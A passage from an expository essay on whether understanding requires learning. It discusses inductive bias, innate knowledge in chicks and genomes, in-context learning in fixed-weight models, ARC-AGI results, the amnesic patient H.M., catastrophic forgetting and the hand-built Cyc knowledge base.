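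In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. If coin flips decide a million yes-or-no answers, the chance that a program at least 20 binary digits shorter than the list can produce it is less than 1 in 500,000. Nearly all possible problems therefore have no pattern that any method could learn. Real data are far simpler, and neural networks favour simple patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images, and networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct labels better than random ones. Even language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

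This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem shows every subject needs its own built-in knowledge. But a preference for simplicity is still a bias the learner has before it sees any data, and it works only because the world is suitably regular. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the rules. In a language with a single word for "red or round", that rule takes no more words to state than "red".

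Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the theorem treats a learning algorithm as purely data-driven, with a fixed bias of its own. Many standard methods instead get their bias from a model that somebody chooses for each application. A botanist, for instance, might tell the berry learner to ignore shininess. The learner would then rely on knowledge from a person who already understands the subject, which the learning requirement was supposed to exclude. A defender of the constitutive claim therefore can't require a system to have learned everything it relies on, since no system could do that.

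### White paper and veined marble

Locke and Leibniz, who argued about Molyneux's question, also disagreed about what a mind has at the start. Locke compared the mind to white paper with nothing written on it, while Leibniz compared it to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to uncover the figure, but the block suits that shape better than others. Locke denied only that people are born with ideas or principles, and took for granted that they could perceive, remember, and compare and combine their ideas. Turing's notebook, with its little mechanism and many blank sheets, is close to Locke's paper.

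Both sides in the modern dispute accept that learning needs a bias, but they disagree about how specific that bias is. **Nativists** think people and animals start with some knowledge of particular subjects, such as objects or numbers. **Empiricists** think more general built-in abilities are enough.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, the best-known nativist about infants, argues in her theory of *core knowledge* that babies have a few inborn systems for dealing with things such as objects, places, numbers and other people. The system for objects leads them to expect an object to hold together, move along a continuous path and continue to exist when hidden. Because younger infants fail to search for hidden objects, the psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that this last expectation, object permanence, doesn't develop until eight or nine months. Later researchers used easier tests, including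 how long babies look at a surprising event, and found signs of it within the first few months. Babies may still have learned it from experience, since a three-month-old has already seen many things pass behind other things.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends the empiricists in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), replying that Locke and his successors always allowed the mind general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. He argues that neural networks became more capable as engineers added parts that do similar jobs, without adding knowledge of particular subjects. Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) takes a similar but more cautious view. A single process of gradual correction, applied to networks that begin with almost no information about their tasks, has produced systems that play games, recognise objects and use language. This weakens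 the old argument that such a process is too limited to explain what people can do, but the process works only inside elaborate architectures that earlier advocates of learning by association never imagined. Rothschild also notes that Spelke herself places learning at the centre of children's development.

A network's success shows what general biases can achieve, but not which biases children have. For example, *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) reviews models that learn many aspects of early language from recorded speech without strong built-in assumptions about language, but warns that they remain very limited as models of infants.

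### What fits into a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that AI researchers greatly overestimate the role of learning. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by mothers of a different species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

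These abilities must come from the genome, but a genome can't contain a wiring diagram of a large brain. Zador's estimate goes like this:

1. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two binary digits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ in total, or a little under a gigabyte.
2. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections.
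3. To specify where one connection goes, one has to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 binary digits.
4. The whole diagram would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ digits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

(A tiny worm with 302 neurons has no such problem, and its wiring is much the same from one individual to the next.)

Zador concludes that this still leaves room for inborn knowledge, though it may seem to favour the empiricists. The genome contains rules for growing a brain, and short rules can produce a great deal of wiring. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

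*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tested whether short rules could produce something more useful than a grid. The researchers used a network with about 600,000 weights that identifies handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome and generated all the weights of the first. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. Afterward, a large network with weights generated by the small one identified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network.

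So a compact description can hold a real ability. The compression was about 300-fold, though, which is far short of what a human brain would need, and the ability was narrow. When the researchers gave the ready-made network pictures of clothing instead, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. (In a harder test with photographs, starting with ready-made early layers did help a network learn to read house numbers.)

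### Chicks with one object in their world

To find out what is built into an animal before it learns, an experimenter must control everything it sees, which nobody could do with a human baby. It is possible with newly hatched chicks because they can walk on their first day and need no parent. Chicks also *imprint*, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore tell which of two objects a chick recognises by watching where it goes.

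In an experiment by the psychologist Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw a single object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from twelve ranges of viewpoint, eleven of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks recognised their object from all twelve, even when its pixels differed more from the views they had already seen than the unfamiliar object's did. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) reported that seeing three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, was enough for chicks to recognise it from new viewpoints.

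These chicks had learned which object was theirs, but they can't have learned from many examples how an object's appearance changes as it turns. Chicks still need the right sort of input. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks that grew up with a line drawing of an object failed to recognise it.

*First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) describes a test of a version of Molyneux's question on other chicks. The chicks spent a day in the dark with wooden cubes that were either smooth or studded with bolts, then saw both kinds in the light, behind a mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one or the other. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth one, while those that had lived with bumpy cubes spent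 45% of theirs near it. The patients in India could hardly match touch with sight in their first days of seeing, but unlike the chicks, they had gone years without clear images. The effect in chicks is modest, and the second group's preference for bumpy cubes was barely distinguishable from chance. But the two groups differed only in what they had touched, so at least some connection between touch and sight must have been in place before they saw anything.

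In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks with a virtual object that never went behind anything. On the fifth day, two screens appeared, and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen during the first minute. On other trials, a screen slid over to the object, covered it and slid back with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chicks again favored the correct screen, although going to where they had last seen the object would not have led them to it.

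The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, and four in a normal world. The strange world was just as predictable as the normal one. Yet when the object stayed hidden, all eight chicks waited by the screen it had gone behind. Like the berry learner faced with "red or round", the four from the strange world didn't learn a simple rule, even after thousands of examples.

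Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching, and they suggest a mechanism. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before it receives any light. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, roughly as an object does. If connections grow stronger between neurons that fire in close succession, this activity could prepare the brain to expect continuous objects.

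The conclusion may be too strong. Before the tests, all these chicks had spent four days watching an object that moved smoothly whenever they could see it. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised instead with an object that visibly jumps about develop impaired object permanence. Chicks might therefore start with a readiness to assume that an object moves out of sight the way it moves in view. That is still a strong bias about objects, but it is less than built-in knowledge that hidden things persist.

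### Networks in the chicks' place

Nativists have often argued that a newborn's experience is too poor to teach it to see. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this for object recognition in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They built a virtual copy of Wood's chambers, moved a simulated chick around inside, and recorded the images it would have seen. Then they trained neural networks on these images without labels, starting from random weights.

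To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers used a linear probe, like those that read the board from the Othello network. Guessing would have been right half the time. Five training methods produced scores between 68.5% and 82.6%. The best of the five gave a revealing result when the researchers varied the number of layers:

| Layers in the network | Before training | After training |
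|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 | 76.1% | 80.3% |

These are convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. An engineer who builds a network this way assumes that nearby points belong together and that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears. Those assumptions put the 34-layer network 26 points above guessing before it had learned anything. The smaller network learned more, though it started with a smaller advantage.

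Vision transformers, another kind of network, have no such assumption built in and must learn how the parts of an image relate. After training, they also matched the chicks. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) reported that convolutional networks outperformed their own transformer by 7.3%, so the built-in assumption helped, but the task did not require it.

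Even a single object gives a chick many different images, because its view changes many times a second as it walks about and tilts its head. If each tenth of a second counts as one image, the chick receives around three million in its first week, whereas the networks needed at most 80,000.

The comparison calls for caution. The probe learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. When the researchers trained the probe on a single range, scores fell but stayed well above chance, and most of the networks they tested could also tell the objects apart with no labels at any stage. Chicks also hatch with a drive to find something to follow, which the networks lacked. Finally, a network's success with general biases shows that such biases are sufficient for the task, but chicks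 may still rely on something more specific.

General biases can also take a network some way towards understanding objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It received one frame and a tenth of a slightly later frame, and had to fill in the rest. To do this, it had to work out how things looked from the first frame and how they moved from the visible pieces of the second. When the researchers then shifted one small patch of a picture, the network usually moved the rest of the same object with it. It scored almost perfectly on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks.

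Aw and colleagues distinguish built-in learning machinery from built-in content, and their network has only the machinery. Still, a task that separates appearance from movement is a well-chosen hint about how the visible world works. The recordings also begin at about five months, after the age at which infants first show signs of object permanence. Neither this network nor those in the virtual chambers was tested for object permanence, where the case for built-in content is strongest. A network with only general biases, raised in the strange world, would presumably learn that objects come out from behind the other screen, but the chicks did not learn this.

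### Did the chick's ancestors learn for it?

If some of what a chick knows comes entirely from inherited wiring, then the chick has knowledge it never learned, which looks like a counterexample to the constitutive claim. One reply is that the chick's lineage did the learning.

This reply draws on Zador, who describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal changes through its own experience. In the outer loop, animals with slightly different genomes breed, and the number of offspring each one leaves acts as a reward signal. Both loops store regularities of the world in the wiring of brains. He suggests that training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so it could equally be called "supervised evolution". The network that identified digits before any training of its own had this kind of history, since all its ability came from the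 training of earlier networks.

Evolution resembles learning, but the original argument was that a system needs a connection with the world that it formed itself and can itself correct, and evolution doesn't provide one. A learner changes in response to its own mistakes. If a chick makes a mistake because its wiring is unsuitable, a fox may eat it and other chicks leave more descendants, but no chick has corrected anything. The four chicks from the strange world did not correct their expectation even after thousands of failures, so they are a poor example of what Thórisson and Kremelberg meant by testing one's knowledge against experience.

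If the lineage's history counts, the constitutive claim survives but excludes very little. The moth's reflex to dive when it hears a bat would qualify, as would every other inherited reflex, and only a creature like Swampman would fail. If only the individual's own history counts, the claim excludes more, but it has an awkward consequence for people. If Spelke is right, nobody ever learned that a ball behind the sofa still exists, and the claim would absurdly imply that adults don't understand this. A defender can sensibly answer that adults have since confirmed it many times, but that only requires people to check a thing rather than learn it, which is what Sutton was willing to accept for machines.

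Appealing to evolution also leaves open how the first biases arose. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* acknowledges that tracing an animal's biases to its ancestors may only push the problem further back, and its reply is speculative. Wolpert's theorem provides part of an answer, because it covers search as well as learning. Averaged over all possible problems, a search that heads for better solutions finds them no more often than one that heads for worse ones. Natural selection is a search through genomes. It succeeds because a small change to a working body usually leaves it working about as well, so the relatives of a successful animal are a good place to look. Nothing had to learn this before evolution could begin, because it only had to be true of the world where the search took place.

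Evolved knowledge fits the practical claim better. According to Zador, the wiring that animals are born with took countless quadrillions of animals and hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Nobody worked it out by reasoning. An individual can have an ability from the start, but some process of trial and correction had to come before it.

### Knowledge from a programmer

Suppose a programmer gives a robot the rule that hidden objects stay where they are until something moves them. The robot never learned this rule, and neither did the chick. Anyone who counts the learning done by the chick's lineage must also count the programmer's education, as with the engineer who typed in a network's weights.

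The chick's ancestors used the same kind of wiring themselves, whereas the programmer held the belief in a different kind of system and typed it into the robot. It's hard to see why this difference should affect what the robot understands, though a defender might object that it does. The chicks' harder test seems more useful. A robot whose only instruction is "go to the place where the object disappeared" will fail when the screen slides away with the object behind it. A robot that combines the rule about hidden objects with what it sees the screen do will pass, and it will also cope with boxes, drawers and lorries. Passing depends on how the robot uses the rule, not on whether the rule came from genes, training or a programmer.

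Where the rule came from does affect how far anyone should trust it. Generations of chicks have put their inherited expectations to use in the real world, and the strange world that defeated them exists only on a laboratory's screens. A programmer's assumption may never have faced any test, or may have passed one under different conditions. (Sutton goes further and thinks engineers do better to leave such knowledge out, but that is advice about design.)

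What counts as built in also depends on the starting point one chooses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains inductive bias with the example of learners given "1, 2 → 3" as a valid string. One might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is also valid because it uses the number line, while another might guess "3, 4 → 3" because it looks for the same characters. The paper argues that a network's first training can give it rule-like biases that researchers once thought only hand-built symbols could supply. The network's developer would count those biases as learned, but a robot that contains a copy of the network has them from the start.

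## Must a system keep learning in order to understand?

Suppose the robot with the copied network works for years and its weights never change. According to the continuing-learning claim, the robot does not fully understand anything if it can no longer learn, however much the original network learned. The claim matters for most AI systems people use, because developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it.

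### Learning with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can still pick up a rule from examples in its input. If someone types "3 gives 7, 5 gives 11, 10 gives 21" and asks what 8 gives, a good language model will answer 17, because doubling a number and adding 1 fits all the examples. The examples affect the model's activity, and therefore its answer, without changing its weights.

Wu cites work from 2023 in which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a network can do this in a simple case. Suppose the rule is "multiply by w", and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. An ordinary learner could start with w = 0 and adjust it in proportion to its errors. With a step size of 0.2, one adjustment gives

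w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so its prediction for 3 is 6. But a network can reach the same prediction without ever storing w:

0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

It multiplies the new number by the number in each earlier example, weights that example's answer by the result, and adds up the weighted answers. Language models contain a mechanism called attention, which combines earlier parts of the input in a broadly similar way. Wu adds that this finding applies to particular models and tasks and is not a general explanation of how models learn from their input.

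What a model learns this way disappears when the session ends, unless someone trains the model on it or the surrounding software saves it to a file.

### Using a map and making one

Wu's two map-reading systems show what a system would be like if it really couldn't learn. Each stores its map of six places as a table that records, for each of the

6 × 5 / 2 = 15

pairs of places, whether a passage connects them. Both use the same search procedure. It lists every place one passage away from the start, then every new place one passage away from those, and so on. A place that first appears in the third round can't be reached in two steps, so the first route found is always a shortest one. Anyone who knows this can trust the systems' answers about routes nobody has ever asked about, as long as the map is accurate. Wu therefore credits both systems with more than their record of correct answers.

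Both systems receive fifteen reports about another network, which are enough to rule out all but one of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible networks. Only one of the systems can use those reports to make a new map.

Perhaps understanding a network includes being able to cope when it changes, but not all coping requires learning. To find the best route if a certain passage were closed, a system only has to ignore that passage during the calculation, and it needn't remember anything afterwards. Keeping track of passages that actually close does require learning. Understanding how the parts of a network depend on one another seems to require only the first ability. Someone who left a town twenty years ago may not know about its new one-way streets but can still understand how the streets fitted together back then.

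Some subjects don't change. The general method that the network found for clock arithmetic won't go out of date, and neither will a person's understanding of why there are infinitely many primes. If a system needs to keep learning only to stay up to date, these cases are exceptions to the claim that understanding requires continued learning.

### Being told a rule and finding it

Wu's second example concerns devices that may or may not have each of four features: a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. That makes sixteen kinds of device. One of six rules decides which kinds belong to a category:

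1. trigger and charge
2. trigger or gate, and charge
3. trigger and no shield
4. trigger or gate, and no shield
5. charge and no shield
6. at least two of trigger, gate and charge

Two systems begin with rule 1 and apply it perfectly. Then the rule for the category changes to rule 2, and both systems receive labelled devices. The first device has a gate, a shield and a charge, and it belongs to the category, which only rules 2 and 6 allow. The second has only a trigger and a gate, and it doesn't belong, which excludes rule 6. One system checks the rules against this evidence, so after two devices it has the right rule and can classify the other fourteen kinds. The other system continues to apply rule 1.

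Wu then gives the second system a way to read descriptions. If someone tells it "trigger or gate, and charge", it adopts the rule and applies it correctly to every device. It has learned something new, but it still can't find a rule from examples. Most people learned most of what they know by being told, and Wu treats this as a different ability from finding rules in examples, not an inferior one.

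Finding a rule from examples that someone else chose is also different from choosing the examples. Suppose two copies of the successful learner can each ask about sixteen devices. One asks about every kind once. The other asks sixteen times about the device with no features and learns nothing, because all six rules exclude that device. Finally, two systems may learn equally well during a session, but one keeps the new rule afterwards while the other returns to its starting state.

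Wu sorts these differences into five achievements:

| What a system has shown | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks something across different presentations | It can recognise the thing in further presentations of those kinds | Whether it can learn to distinguish new things |
| It applies a rule or map by a sound method | It can handle untested cases that the rule or map covers | Whether it could have found the rule or map |
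| It learns rules from complete descriptions | It can learn from other descriptions of that sort | Whether it can learn from examples |
| It learns from examples that settle the answer | It can learn similar rules from examples | Whether it can choose informative examples |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | It can do so again under similar conditions | Whether it can retain more, or for longer |

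The rows don't rank systems by intelligence, because one system may keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another makes excellent maps but loses them when its memory is cleared. Wu places the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet in the first row and the clock-arithmetic network in the second. A language model that reads the rules of a new game and then plays it belongs in the third row.

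Wu argues only that evidence of one achievement doesn't automatically establish another. A system could be able to use knowledge but completely unable to acquire it, so the claim that understanding requires continued learning is harder to defend by citing how well learners perform. The argument can't prove or refute that claim. Wu also doesn't claim that a system must be able to learn in order to have a concept, that any real model resembles the system that can't learn, or that a model with fixed weights can't acquire anything.

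### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) made a related distinction between having a skill and acquiring one. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from them. Skill, he wrote, is "merely the output of the process". With unlimited built-in knowledge or data, a developer could make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, but the system might still be unable to do a new one.

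A system that can't acquire any skill has no intelligence by this definition, but it may still have understanding, because understanding, like skill, could be part of the output of intelligence. An elderly engineer who now learns slowly may understand bridges better than a quick student. The definition itself is also open to question. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

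Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, which is the fourth achievement in Wu's table. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models that answered without first reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, but models that reasoned at length had made rapid progress. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the foundation's yearly competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

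A correct grid does not prove that a model has found the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) describes a test in which models also had to define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and run the rule backwards. Claude Opus 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid for 87.6% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests for only 37.6%. Some drop is inevitable, since five tests offer more chances to fail than one. Still, the model often produced the right grid but failed at least one test that we would expect someone who understood the rule to pass.

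Familiarity with the puzzles can also raise scores. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Its training data evidently included such puzzles, so the model may have had less to work out.

The interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has a few keys and can click on cells, and it must find out what they do. The games contain no words or numbers. They rely on the sort of knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as that objects persist, along with simple geometry and physics. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

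(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the difficulty to memory. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of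 one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

By September the test was nearly solved. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model has very different scores depending on what it could carry from one move to the next, and the December results that Faisal reports show a similar gap:

| Model | With only the notes it chose to keep | With its reasoning preserved too |
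|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September, highest reasoning setting) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with notes alone, at 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the position.

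Other systems have done something similar with ordinary files and programs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. With their weights unchanged, the models scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an agent that recorded the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without having its weights trained on the test games.

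These players achieve more than the fourth row of Wu's table requires, because they choose their own observations. They find out how an unfamiliar game works and what counts as winning by acting, while their weights stay fixed. So anyone who says that a model with fixed weights can no longer learn must mean that it can't retain what it learns in its weights. It's hard to see why it should matter so much where the learning is stored. The scores suggest that retaining what the model has worked out matters a great deal, but they rise just as well when software stores it.

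The games are a limited test of learning. The score counts actions but not computation. It also ignores the huge amount of text a model learned from beforehand, whereas Chollet's definition takes all experience into account. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that tests in this family measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Success in a game also doesn't show that a model could build on what it learned there a year later, as a person can.

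### People who cannot form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed much of the hippocampus and some surrounding tissue from both sides of his brain. Researchers called him H.M. until he died in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures, but afterwards he could form very few new lasting memories. He forgot conversations within minutes and treated psychologists as strangers even after they had worked with him for years.

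He had also lost his memory of some of the years before the operation, but much of what he knew survived. He scored above average on an intelligence test, held conversations and enjoyed crosswords. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to remember the number 584, he could still recall it 15 minutes later. He explained that 5, 8 and 4 add up to 17, so if you remember the 8, you can subtract it from 17 to get 9, then split 9 into 5 and 4. Soon afterwards he had forgotten both the number and the method. But he had devised the method himself from how the numbers relate to one another, and it would be very odd to say that he didn't understand it because he would soon forget it.

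H.M. could still learn, so he is not a clear counterexample to the claim that a system must keep learning in order to understand. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. He could later draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after his operation. In the decades after the operation, he learned hardly any of the new words that entered English, but he did learn a few facts about people who had become famous.

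In 2004 Brian Skotko and colleagues gave the amnesic patient Henry Molaison crosswords with clues about events after 1953. Over several days he got better at finding answers that were words he already knew, such as "polio" for the disease that the Salk vaccine prevents, but he didn't improve when the answers were also new to him. The researchers concluded that he could learn new facts, at least temporarily, if he could attach them to old knowledge.

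So H.M. had more ways of learning than a model with fixed weights has between sessions. Within a session, the model has the advantage, because it can draw on hundreds of pages of earlier conversation, while H.M. lost his place when distracted. His understanding also may not have survived intact. The psychologist Donald MacKay argued that H.M. had unusual difficulty with ambiguous sentences, though others have disputed that his operation was the cause. His case counts against the view that understanding requires the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events, but not against the view that it requires some ability to learn.

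To test that stricter view, imagine a drug that prevents every lasting change in the brain for an hour. An engineer takes it, and a colleague asks her why a bridge of an unfamiliar design is sagging. She works out the cause and explains it correctly. If the stricter view is right, she stopped fully understanding bridges when she took the drug and started again when it wore off. But someone who believed this would still expect her to behave as usual during the hour, and only to forget it afterward.

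She had to keep the question in mind while she answered it, and one might call that learning during the hour. If the drug stopped that too, she would forget the beginning of each sentence before she heard the end, and couldn't explain anything. This would show that she needs a working memory to think, but it wouldn't be evidence that she has to keep learning about bridges. A language model with fixed weights also has this sort of memory.

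### Why new learning erases old knowledge

Developers usually don't let a model's weights keep changing after release, partly because training a network on something new tends to damage what it has already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that involve adding 1, then on sums that involve adding 2. The network learned the second set but quickly lost most of the first. Researchers call this **catastrophic forgetting**.

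It happens because the same weights contribute to many answers. Take a network with only two weights, whose output is

w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂.

Both weights are 1, so the network correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3. The network now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would produce both correct outputs, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂. If training alternates between the old example and the new one, the weights approach 3 and −1.

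People forget too, but a child who learns to add 2 can still add 1. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain uses two systems to keep new learning from erasing old learning. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the cortex learns from them slowly as the brain replays them mixed with older ones. This would help explain why H.M. kept much of his old knowledge but could add little to it.

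Networks can also replay old examples, but somebody has to store the examples and pay for the extra training. Another approach, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is to estimate which weights matter most for earlier tasks and make them harder to change. Several results from 2025 and early 2026 go further with language models:

- **Changing very few weights.** Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model a large number of small memory slots, of which it uses only a few at a time. They then updated only the slots that were much more active for the new facts than for ordinary text. Training all the weights on new facts cut the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%, and a common method that trains a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their method cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.
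- **Staying close to the old behaviour.** Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a model forgets less if it learns a new task by reinforcement than if it imitates supplied answers, even when it ends up equally good at the task. Reinforcement strengthens good answers that the model already gives some of the time, so its behaviour has less far to move.
- **Making a session's learning last.** In 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model a worked example in its input and used its improved answers to train the same model to answer without the example. It learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

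The third method turns what a model can pick up during a session into a change in its weights, which normally doesn't happen in a released model. It is too early to say the problem is solved, since learning a few skills in a row is much easier than learning every day for years. In another 2025 experiment, Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on those notes. Without seeing the passage again, it answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

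Catastrophic forgetting is also a problem for the claim that a system must keep learning in order to understand. If McCloskey and Cohen had saved a copy of their network after the first set of sums and never trained it again, the copy could not have learned to add 2, but it would still have been able to add 1. The network that kept learning mostly lost that ability.

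## How should a system that acquires knowledge be designed?

Anyone building a machine to know a great deal about the world must decide what to build in and what to have it learn. The practical claim is that people could in principle build in everything, but in practice only learning works. Engineers have divided the work in at least five ways, and how well those designs have worked is the best test of the claim so far.

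### Writing the knowledge by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table isn't a table.

To find common-sense facts, Lenat's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse because barns don't have heads. The staff would write this knowledge down in a logical language, generalise it as far as it stayed true (animals have heads, and only one each) and check the result by hand.

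A good generalisation could save an enormous amount of typing. Among 10,000 kinds of living thing, there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million

pairs, and Cyc needs to know that nothing is both a moose and a mouse. Instead of entering the pairs, the team gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, which is that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

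Cyc infers answers from its rules rather than just looking them up. If a parent sees a daughter take her first step, for example, Cyc can infer that the parent is smiling, because daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. It can also print the whole argument. But each rule is only usually true. If a conclusion needed six rules, and each held 95% of the time independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

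Cyc's reasoning also needed a lot of work by hand. One general theorem prover could in principle use every rule, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and Lenat's team switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such lengthy reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner.

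By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of handwritten entries and had taken 2,000 person-years of work, two-thirds of what Turing's sixty programmers would have needed. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that it cost 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence, though the company's secrecy makes this harder to judge. Lenat never meant Cyc to remain entirely handwritten. In a passage from Liu's essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025), Lenat predicts that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments, but this breakthrough never came.

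Cyc's customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Developers of language models have spent far more than Cyc's did, which could make the comparison unfair, but it isn't clear that more money would have helped Cyc. When Lenat's company tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work lost coherence.

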